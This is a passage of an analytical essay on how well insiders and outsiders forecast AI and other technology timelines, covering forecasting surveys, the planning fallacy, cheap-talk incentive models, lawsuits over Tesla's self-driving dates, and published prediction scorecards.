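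These forecasters gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so about 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Epoch AI attributes most of the revenue miss to underestimated growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

Outsiders can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. When Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had only 15 forecasters, their median forecast was 65.7%. The actual best score was 40.7%, below the 25th percentile of their forecast.

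The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Nobody could resolve a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. When a company rates its own models, outsiders have to forecast its willingness to publish a high risk rating as well as the technology.

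### How outsiders weighed an insider's claim

Mathematics is the best example so far of insiders forecasting better than outsiders. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving one. That July Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In September 2026 AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

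OpenAI, not DeepMind, solved it, so Hassabis was more right about the field's progress than about his own company's. He also deserves less credit for saying "might" than he would for stating a probability.

LEAP had asked its panellists for the probability that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to. For 2030 the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, said 40%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says Hassabis's statement influenced his number most. He had to decide whether the head of DeepMind was "a serious person", and was surprised that the other panellists seemed to have given the statement so little weight.

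The question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, and he will almost certainly be right even though the solution came in 2026. The 2030 question depends on how fast mathematicians check the work. The institute took seven years to accept the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes seven years again, a panellist who said 20% will get a better score than Mayland, even though Mayland was more right about AI.

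### What the open surveys ask

The widest gap between insiders and outsiders appears in an Anthropic survey that put mostly the same questions to 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

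The two groups' answers about work reflect different jobs as well as different beliefs. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, which AI already does well, and a nurse who says 10% may judge nursing just as well as they judge software. The discovery question allows a fairer comparison because both groups forecast the same event. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a month after the survey. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a scorer who accepts that result as Nobel-level would already mark the staff as right.

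As in the survey of fusion companies, the percentages are shares of respondents, so 91% of staff saying yes doesn't mean the typical employee is 91% sure.

LEAP's latest dates are for a different event from the one the Anthropic staff forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available product that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. One brilliant result in chemistry would satisfy the Nobel question even if AI still lagged behind good tax lawyers and so fell short of AGI. The same person can consistently expect the discovery in 2028 and AGI in 2050.

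The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance is therefore closer to 2057.

Strictly, the panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Sceptical colleagues could delay that agreement even if the technology itself arrived no later. According to the updates to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of an earlier question of this type after readers pointed out that forecasting a panel's verdict differs from forecasting the event.

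### Outside dates that moved as well

Outsiders revise their dates too, and usually publish more of their reasoning than executives do. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow for two reasons. He had placed them halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress continued at the faster rate. He had also misread steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

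The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier after the group improved its model and evidence, and the group said it felt somewhat more confident. The update forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates this date from METR's measurements of task length.

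The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, is easy to score unfairly because, as Todd notes, it described the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than its authors' median dates. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of about 2031 for AGI. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

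In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A smooth curve through those two points implies that the 2033 date should move six months to a year later if a year passes without AGI and the forecasters learn nothing else. The exact shift depends on whether "by 2029" means the start or the end of that year. Most executives give dates without the probabilities needed to work out how much they should move.

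In LEAP, superforecasters revised their ratings of AI's importance more than experts did. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In 2022 they expected slower progress than experts, but they now expect it to be about as fast or slightly faster.

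### Who becomes an insider, and who a sceptic

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that Anthropic's staff and the public agree about what AI can do today but differ in what they expect by 2030. According to the summary, the researchers attribute this gap to the two groups' different experience of AI. Self-selection could produce the same gap even if the staff had no special knowledge, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to work for an AI company.

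The odds that a US adult expects the discovery are 39 to 61. For an Anthropic employee they are 91 to 9, about 16 times higher. If US adults stand in for the pool of possible staff, selection alone could explain the gap only if believers were about 16 times as likely as doubters to end up at Anthropic. Selection that strong seems plausible, because few doubters apply to a company founded on the belief that powerful AI is coming, and employees who stop believing this can leave. Better evidence would come from asking the same questions of new recruits in their first week and of people who turned down an offer.

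Skeptics can have a professional stake in their forecasts too. A commentator known for criticizing hype loses readers by conceding that the hype was right, much as a chief executive loses investors by naming a late date. Expert forecasters can also have a stake. In the autumn of 2025, the statistician Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two (both quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*). By July 2026, several AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Silver was the insider on this question, and his estimate for his own profession was much too long.

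Self-selection would matter less if people's long-run views correlated with their short-run accuracy, because scorers could then use early results to judge the believers. So far the two have shown little connection. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later (−0.01 and 0.06 on average, with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2). Accuracy in the 2022 tournament also had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk.

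### Who was closer on which questions

Insiders and experts predicted the growth of AI capabilities over one to three years more accurately than other forecasters, especially in mathematics. Their advantage came mostly from expecting existing trends to continue. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says outsiders who forecast AI capabilities well did so by expecting exponential trends to continue. His example is the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts of chatbots followed by AI agents held up. This approach required no confidential company information. On benchmarks less than a year ahead, well-informed outsiders did about as well as could be expected.

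Outsiders have the better record on technologies that have to be built, installed and approved, as the climate questions and the dates for robotaxis and fusion suggest. A LEAP question that is still open will add to the evidence. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland expects 2.2%, because each city brings new regulations and physical work.

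Outsiders' revenue forecasts were far too low, but no comparable insider forecasts exist. AI companies see their own sales every day, so they can probably forecast revenue better than outsiders months ahead, but not necessarily years ahead. The people closest to AI have forecast politics and public opinion poorly. Nardo finds that the political and cultural forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly failed, and respondents to the 2025 survey expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

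Nobody yet knows whether insiders or outsiders are better at forecasting AGI. One question from the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' log score will be −4.6 and the experts' −2.4. If he doesn't, the scores will be −0.01 and −0.09. Relative to the experts, the superforecasters could therefore lose far more on this question than they could gain.

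## How incentives shape announced dates

Executives may announce dates that are too early because they believe them or because an early date benefits them. An honest optimist tends to make the same mistake with every audience, so past delays are a good guide to the next one. Someone who gives an early date for gain will probably exaggerate more to investors than in a letter to a regulator, so a forecaster correcting for this has to consider the audience and what was at stake.

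### Over-optimism without a motive

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nothing to sell. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in Canadian university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They first telephoned 37 students finishing an honours thesis and asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. Later studies covered everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and relied on the students' own reports.

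| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Lead-time ratio | Finished by the predicted date | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 29.7% | Not asked |
| School task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| School task planned for the coming two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43.6% | 83.5% |

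The averages leave out tasks that were still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, including four theses that were incomplete two semesters later, so the real delays were longer. Fewer than half of the thesis students finished by the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could.

The students may have predicted early dates to look efficient. Buehler and colleagues tested this by telling some of the 104 students in the second study that the researchers would compare each prediction with the actual finishing time. These students were just as over-optimistic as the others. The students' high stated confidence also suggests that they believed their predictions. Because a student gains very little from an early date, the result shows that over-optimism doesn't need an incentive, but not how much a large incentive would add.

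In the last study in the table, students thought aloud while making their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about possible problems. When they explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame temporary outside causes specific to that project. An executive who blames each year's delay on a new one-off problem can sincerely believe that next year will be different. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

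The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew that these students usually took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted could have made a good forecast from their dates. Outsiders may overcorrect, though, since observers in the final experiment overestimated how long other people would take.

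External deadlines strongly affected when people finished. In the second study, 62 students had a deadline for their school task, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0, and about 81% met the deadline. A date in a contract with a penalty, like Helion's with Microsoft, may therefore deserve more trust than a date a company sets for itself, although no deadline helps if the technology doesn't work.

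*Backward planning* reviews later studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks. Large companies are harder to study because their projects are few and rarely alike. The best evidence on senior managers comes from their answers to a question that didn't involve promoting a product.

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market's return from finance chiefs and other executives over ten years. Each executive gave a range meant to contain the return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. According to *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook summary from McGraw Hill, the executives put an 80% chance on a return within 14.5% of their forecast, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points. The 14.5 figure is consistent with the 36% only if it was the width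 of the whole range, because a range reaching 14.5 points on each side would have contained the return about 62% of the time if returns followed a bell curve.

The executives who gave the narrowest ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own firms' prospects. Too narrow a range around a deadline makes a long delay look almost impossible. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, which follows finance chiefs over time, found that they widened their ranges after the market surprised them, but not by enough to become calibrated.

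### Why an interested speaker's date carries limited information

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that nobody can check in time. Suppose a technology will arrive at some point in the next ten years, with every moment equally likely, and only the chief executive knows when. Investors want to estimate the date accurately, but she wants them to expect the technology one year earlier than it will arrive.

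Suppose an executive knows when her system will arrive, while investors know only that it will come within ten years and consider every date equally likely. She wants them to expect it one year earlier than it will arrive. If investors believed the date she announced, she would subtract a year. Once they noticed, they would add a year back, so she would subtract two, and no exact date would stay believable. She can still credibly say either "within seven years" or "later than that". Investors who hear the first statement expect 3.5 years on average, and those who hear the second expect 8.5. If the true answer is seven years, she wants them to believe six, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so she doesn't mind which statement she makes. She prefers the first statement if the system will arrive sooner than that and the second if it will arrive later, so she has no reason to lie.

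The vague statement cuts investors' typical error from 2.9 years to 1.8. But if the executive wanted to shift their belief by 2.5 years or more, she would say "soon" whatever the truth, and they would learn nothing from it.

The simplest version of the model ignores how a company's past announcements affect its reputation. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010), named after the software industry's word for products that are announced and then delivered very late or never, models firms that announce products early and care about their reputation. It finds that such announcements can carry partial information about a product's quality. Defenders of early announcements go further and argue that getting caught lying would damage a firm's reputation too much for lying to be worthwhile. That argument depends on customers and investors remembering the old dates, which a rolling deadline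 forecast makes easy to forget.

Concern for reputation can also distort forecasts. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that if the audience expects honest forecasts, a forecaster who wants to look well informed will shift their forecast towards the consensus, because an unusual forecast is more likely to look like a mistake. Several carmakers and technology companies named dates around 2020 or 2021 for self-driving cars, which fits this theory, but they may equally have been looking at the same evidence.

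Forecasters who compete for a single prize have the opposite incentive. Suppose ten commentators each name the year a technology will arrive, and the prize is attention, split among those who are right. All of them think 2032 has a 20% chance and 2028 an 8% chance. If nine say 2032, the tenth can expect 2% of the prize by joining them (a tenth of 20%) and 8% by naming 2028 alone. Naming 2045 alone would also be better than joining them if that year had a 3% chance. Such contests reward very late dates as well as very early ones, so they may affect well-known sceptics as much as enthusiasts.

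*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines reputation, contests and bias in one model. The evidence it reviews comes largely from financial analysts, who forecast other people's companies, so it is weak evidence of how strong each motive is for an executive with a product to launch. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani), people paid for appearing well informed reported truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed they were honest.

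Investors can also bias announced dates through their choice of whom to fund, even when every founder forecasts honestly. Suppose a technology will take ten years to build, and ten founders make honest estimates that are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of two years. The earliest of the ten estimates will average about 6.9 years. If investors back the founder with the earliest date, the funded company's forecast will be about three years too optimistic on average, though its founder sincerely believes it. A chief executive's sincerity therefore doesn't rule out an effect of incentives on the date.

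### What firms' records show

Late delivery was common in the software industry well before companies were selling AI. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and 47% were more than three months late. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a consultancy, 84% missed their schedule, their budget or some of their planned features, so that figure doesn't measure lateness alone. Firms cancelled more than 30% of the projects before completion. Most software projects have no public audience, so over-optimism probably explains much of this.

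Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that had missed a date for introducing a product and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million. That loss may still be smaller than the gain from announcing an early date. If the date raises a company's value by 10% and the company sells new shares before announcing the delay, it can still gain overall. Investors who already expect a company to be late will hardly mark down its shares for another delay, so a chief executive with a poor record may have less to lose from each new date than one with a good record.

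Investors can more easily learn whom to trust from earnings forecasts than from technology dates, because managers issue earnings forecasts often and the results arrive within months. Hutton and Stocken (2009) found that share prices reacted more strongly to a forecast when the firm's earlier forecasts had been accurate. Rogers and Stocken (2005) found that forecasts were more biased in managers' favor when investors would have had difficulty detecting the bias. Dates for new technology are much harder to check than next quarter's profit, so the same managers' dates would probably be even more biased.

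Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, while the market ignored announcements that a firm could easily take back. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a signed contract or a finished factory than to a date given in an interview, which they can do without knowing what the speaker believes.

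### What a date can buy

The most obvious gain from a forecast is capital, as with Helion's funding rounds, but it may also bring in money from customers. Thomas LoSavio added $8,000 worth of driving software to a Tesla he had recently bought, a few months after reading two of Musk's statements from 2016, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). One was that new Teslas had the hardware for level 5 driving. Tesla spends nothing on traditional advertising, and a court found that it "reaches consumers directly through its website", its events and Musk's Twitter account, as quoted in Tushnet's *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Musk's forecasts therefore serve some of the purpose of paid advertising.

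An early date can also make a rival hesitate. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm and a possible competitor, neither of which knows the size of the market for a new product. The established firm may falsely announce a product to keep the competitor out. The gains in recruitment and policy are harder to measure. Engineers would rather join the company that expects to be first, and officials pay more attention to a technology that is two years away than to one twenty years away. Anthropic included its date for powerful AI in advice to the White House, where an early date strengthened the case for acting quickly, whether or not the company believed that date.

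### What a missed date costs in court

In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives most forecasts a "safe harbour" from investor lawsuits. A company is not liable to investors for a mistaken forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings were inadequate, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

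In January 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of an investor lawsuit over Tesla's 2017 statements that it would be able to build 5,000 cars a week. All 15 statements at issue qualified as forward-looking, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *Ninth Circuit* (2021). Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but their doubts alone did not prove an intent to deceive, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*.

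The law protects private companies less. The safe harbour covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Helion cannot use it, and Anthropic could not use it for forecasts connected with its planned share listing. Both would have to rely on courts' general reluctance to treat a sincere opinion as fraud.

Investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving from 2019 to 2023, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2024. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal. They considered eight statements about timing and found that at least four were clearly opinions. An opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, and the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't honestly believe his dates. Musk had sold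 many shares, but he sold them after the disclosures that hurt the price, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026.

The ruling is weak evidence that Musk was sincere. The judges decided only that the complaint did not contain enough to go forward, so nobody examined Tesla's internal schedules. A forecaster doesn't need proof of fraud, and one document in the case is more useful than the ruling. In late 2020 and March 2021, Tesla wrote to the California DMV about its driving software. It said Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and was equivocal about whether it could reach full autonomy by the end of the year. In January 2021, Musk had told investors he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably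 than a person that year. Tesla sounded less sure with a regulator than Musk did with investors, as one would expect if he announced dates strategically. Cautious lawyers writing on behalf of a sincere optimist could have produced the same difference.

A second investors' suit is pending in Texas. According to CFO Dive, it accuses Tesla of concealing risks in its driving technology and covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day the Austin taxi service opened. Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* records that Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit in April 2026, arguing that the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California.

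Consumer law is stricter in one respect, because buyers can bring a claim over what an advertisement led them to believe even if the seller was sincere. LoSavio's case includes claims under several California consumer statutes as well as fraud and negligence claims. In August 2025 a judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 16 October 2026 because too much depended on what each buyer had seen before paying, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The court did not rule on whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the case continues. But few buyers would sue separately over $8,000, so if the decision stands, Tesla will probably pay far less.

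The California DMV went furthest, deciding in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its driving software, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend Tesla's licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

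Later that month Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the finding, saying it "wrongfully and baselessly" labels the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla had already changed the names, so it had little left to gain in California except its reputation.

None of these cases has led to a penalty for a missed date. The DMV's case was about product names and a description of what the cars were designed to do, which Tesla had used since May 2021. The decision came more than four years later. A company that says "we expect" and adds a page of warnings runs little legal risk in the United States, even if it names a new date every year. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to hedge, and scorers should not read a hedge in an investor presentation as a sign of real doubt.

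### Whether AI dates are hype

AI companies need enormous amounts of money, and a date for AGI makes it easier to explain why. Some critics conclude that the dates are marketing. The strongest evidence against this comes from people who named early dates before they had much to sell. Kurzweil chose 2029 in 1999, and Legg chose 2028 in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up. In the survey of Anthropic's staff, 91% of those who responded expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which suggests that the belief reaches well below the chief executive. Many of the staff presumably own shares, but one employee's survey answer can't do much to raise the share price.

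Critics have a better case against particular statements. Altman hedges his dates for superintelligence with words like "possible", and OpenAI used its own measurements to declare that it had met its research-intern goal. Both practices would help a company get publicity from a date without risking a miss, although a careful and sincere forecaster might also hedge.

Spending is another check on announced dates, because people who believe a date should be willing to spend money on it. In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if a "country of geniuses" was so close. In Fortune's report on the interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), Amodei says he really believes such models could exist in one to two years, but that the revenue might take another one, two or even five years. A company has to reserve data centres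 one to two years ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and if that continued it could justify buying about $1 trillion of computing power. If the company bought that much and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

An executive can trust his own forecast and still decline a purchase that depends on it. If a purchase would double the company's value when the revenue arrives on time and destroy the company when it doesn't, it is worth making only if the chance of being on time is above 50%. If success would add just a quarter to the company's value, the chance has to be above 80%.

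Amodei's stated probability was far below that. That month he gave even odds of powerful AI within one to three years. If the 50% point was two years away and the hazard rate was constant, the chance by mid-2027 was about 38%, and the revenue would still have had to follow. His caution is what one would expect if he believed his numbers, though it would have cast doubt on a claim to be 90% sure of mid-2027.

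His spending was still large. In November 2025 Anthropic committed $50 billion to American data centres, about five times the roughly $10 billion of yearly revenue that Ma mentions. A company that expected ordinary growth would not have committed that much. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, but a purchase sized for a trillion dollars could still have ruined it.

Spending is a limited test of when a company expects AGI. Investors provide most of the money, so a founder who loses the bet doesn't bear the whole loss. Amodei also had a reason to make restraint sound wise, since Anthropic was spending less than some competitors. He accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly. Data centres pay off if AI becomes a very useful product, even without AGI, so the $200 billion that Amazon planned to spend in 2026 is evidence that it expects demand for AI,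 but only weak evidence of when it expects AGI.

A similar test works when a company could easily have met a date and didn't. Musk claimed that Tesla could have done its coast-to-coast drive in 2018 by preparing specially for the route, according to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking*. If that is true, he gave up an easy way to keep a public promise, which someone interested only in sales would have taken. *Honest Thinking* argues that Musk believed his dates and thought the problem was easier than it was. However, the evidence for the 2018 claim is Musk's own word, given after the deadline had passed.

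### Incentives to name a later date

Some incentives push dates later. A manager who will be judged against a date has reason to add a margin, and a company that beats its forecast gets better headlines than one that only meets it. Tesla started making the Model Y in 40% of the lead time it had stated. The company may have padded its forecast, or the work may have gone well.

An early date can also hurt sales, because customers who expect a better model next year may not buy this year's. Competitors can infer from it that the company thinks the market is worth entering, which gives the company a reason to say nothing until the product is ready. Executives who privately expect an early date but fear a reputation for wild claims may announce one closer to the consensus, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts.

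Fear of regulation is probably the most important of these incentives for AI. A company that tells a government that AGI is two years away invites rules, licences and perhaps a pause. A company that opposes such rules has reason to tell legislators that AGI is distant, even if it tells investors that AGI is close. Anthropic's early date does not fit that pattern, since the company has asked for more government attention and Amodei has argued for slowing down. Critics answer that rules can help a leading company by burdening smaller rivals, so this is not conclusive evidence of sincerity.

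Incentives to announce later dates matter most for products close to launch, when the company knows its schedule and will soon have to meet it. A forecaster who stretched every company's timeline by the same factor would make these padded dates less accurate.

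## Existing scorecards and the rules for a fair one

Companies rarely face legal consequences for missing a date, so people who publish scorecards do most of the checking. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Every January, including in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks rescores the dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight that he published on 1 January 2018. A forum post, *2025 in AI predictions*, grades what various people predicted for that year. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is an online timeline of AI predictions made since 1950.

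| Scorecard | Who chose the statements | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Its authors, from their own predictions | The same authors | 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69 |
| Brooks | Brooks, in 2018 | Brooks | Slightly too optimistic overall |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | The post's author, from whatever came to hand | The same author, with some self-evaluations | 1 correct, 1 partly correct, 10 wholly, mostly or probably false |
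| Keenable | Keenable, which took only misses | Keenable, citing other people's assessments | 44 misses |

The State of AI Report gives two hit rates, 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partial hits. A partial hit is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a condition, for example because a different company did it. Counting partial hits as full hits would give 67%. How partial hits are scored matters most for the ten predictions from 2025, five of which were partial, so that year's hit rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The report warns readers to be suspicious of the partial grades and prints a justification for every verdict.

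Every prediction has a deadline of about a year, so the record has no backlog of pending cases. But the predictions carry no probabilities. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events were unlikely. They may be right, but nobody recorded beforehand how unlikely the events looked. A 48% hit rate is good if informed outsiders would have given the events a 30% chance on average, and poor if they would have said 60%.

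Brooks dates his predictions in three ways. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050. He has never edited the original wording and records outcomes in a separate column. Many readers in 2018 thought he was too pessimistic.

A "no earlier than" date can be far too optimistic and still count as accurate. Brooks now thinks his dates for people living on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as not wrong when those years arrive. A scorer could assume that a forecaster who gives a "no earlier than" date sees a 10% chance of the event happening by then, and apply the pinball loss. If the event comes 20 years after the date, the penalty is 2 points, compared with 10 if the date had been a median.

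In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven predictions in mid-2026, before they were due. One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo could not go from about ten cities in 2026 to 50 in 2027, and he left out Tesla because its taxis still had human drivers in them or following behind. Tesla now carries passengers with no employee in the car in eight metropolitan areas. Brooks will probably still be right, but grading the prediction 18 months early gained him little, and his verdict is already less certain.

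Brooks also relaxed his definition of "driverless" for that prediction to include cars that remote staff can help, which made it harder for him to be right. But in 2018 he also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Under the relaxed definition, Waymo already offers this, so the prediction is wrong. Brooks uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but depend on people behind the scenes, and he still claims accuracy for those predictions. His argument about Waymo's remote staff is reasonable, but the same definition should apply to both predictions.

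*2025 in AI predictions* calls its set a convenience sample, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Nine of the ten false predictions were too optimistic. The tenth was by Jessica Taylor, who says in her self-evaluation that she underestimated progress. A dozen predictions that one person happened to notice can't show how accurate AI forecasters are in general. The verdicts also don't reflect how confident each forecaster was. A forecaster who posts as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and the post marks this "False". A 99% forecast would have received the same mark.

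Keenable's list can't produce a hit rate because it leaves out every prediction that came true. An earlier version listed one missed prediction for each of 29 named forecasters. Keenable wrote at the top that 12 of the 29 had missed deadlines in the last ten years, which is easy to misread as meaning that the other 17 had done well. Those 17 had also missed, but they had made their predictions before 2016.

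The list also includes people who forecast well. David Levy won his original bet about chess computers in 1978 but is listed because he lost later extensions of it. Shane Legg is listed because Keenable graded the early tail of his probabilistic forecast. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance of happening by some date expects that it won't happen by then.

### When "just off on timing" is a fair defence

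Philip Tetlock avoided selective choice by writing the questions himself. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. These experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields and, on some subjects, simple base rates. The study did not show that they were no better than chance, though the Journal of Accountancy reported that they did no better than dart-throwing monkeys. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated the result.

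Outside a study, a pundit can word a forecast so that it can't be proved wrong. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) gives the example of one who says that a politician "could get elected" and can claim to have been right whether the politician wins or loses. In Tetlock's study, experts whose forecasts were clear enough to be proved wrong used other defences. One of the most common was that they had been right about the event and just off on the timing.

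The date is part of a deadline forecast, so an event that arrives late still counts as a miss. But the defence that only the timing was wrong can fairly answer the charge that the speaker misunderstood the subject. This holds only if the event has happened, the delay was short compared with the stated lead time, and everyone else gets the same allowance.

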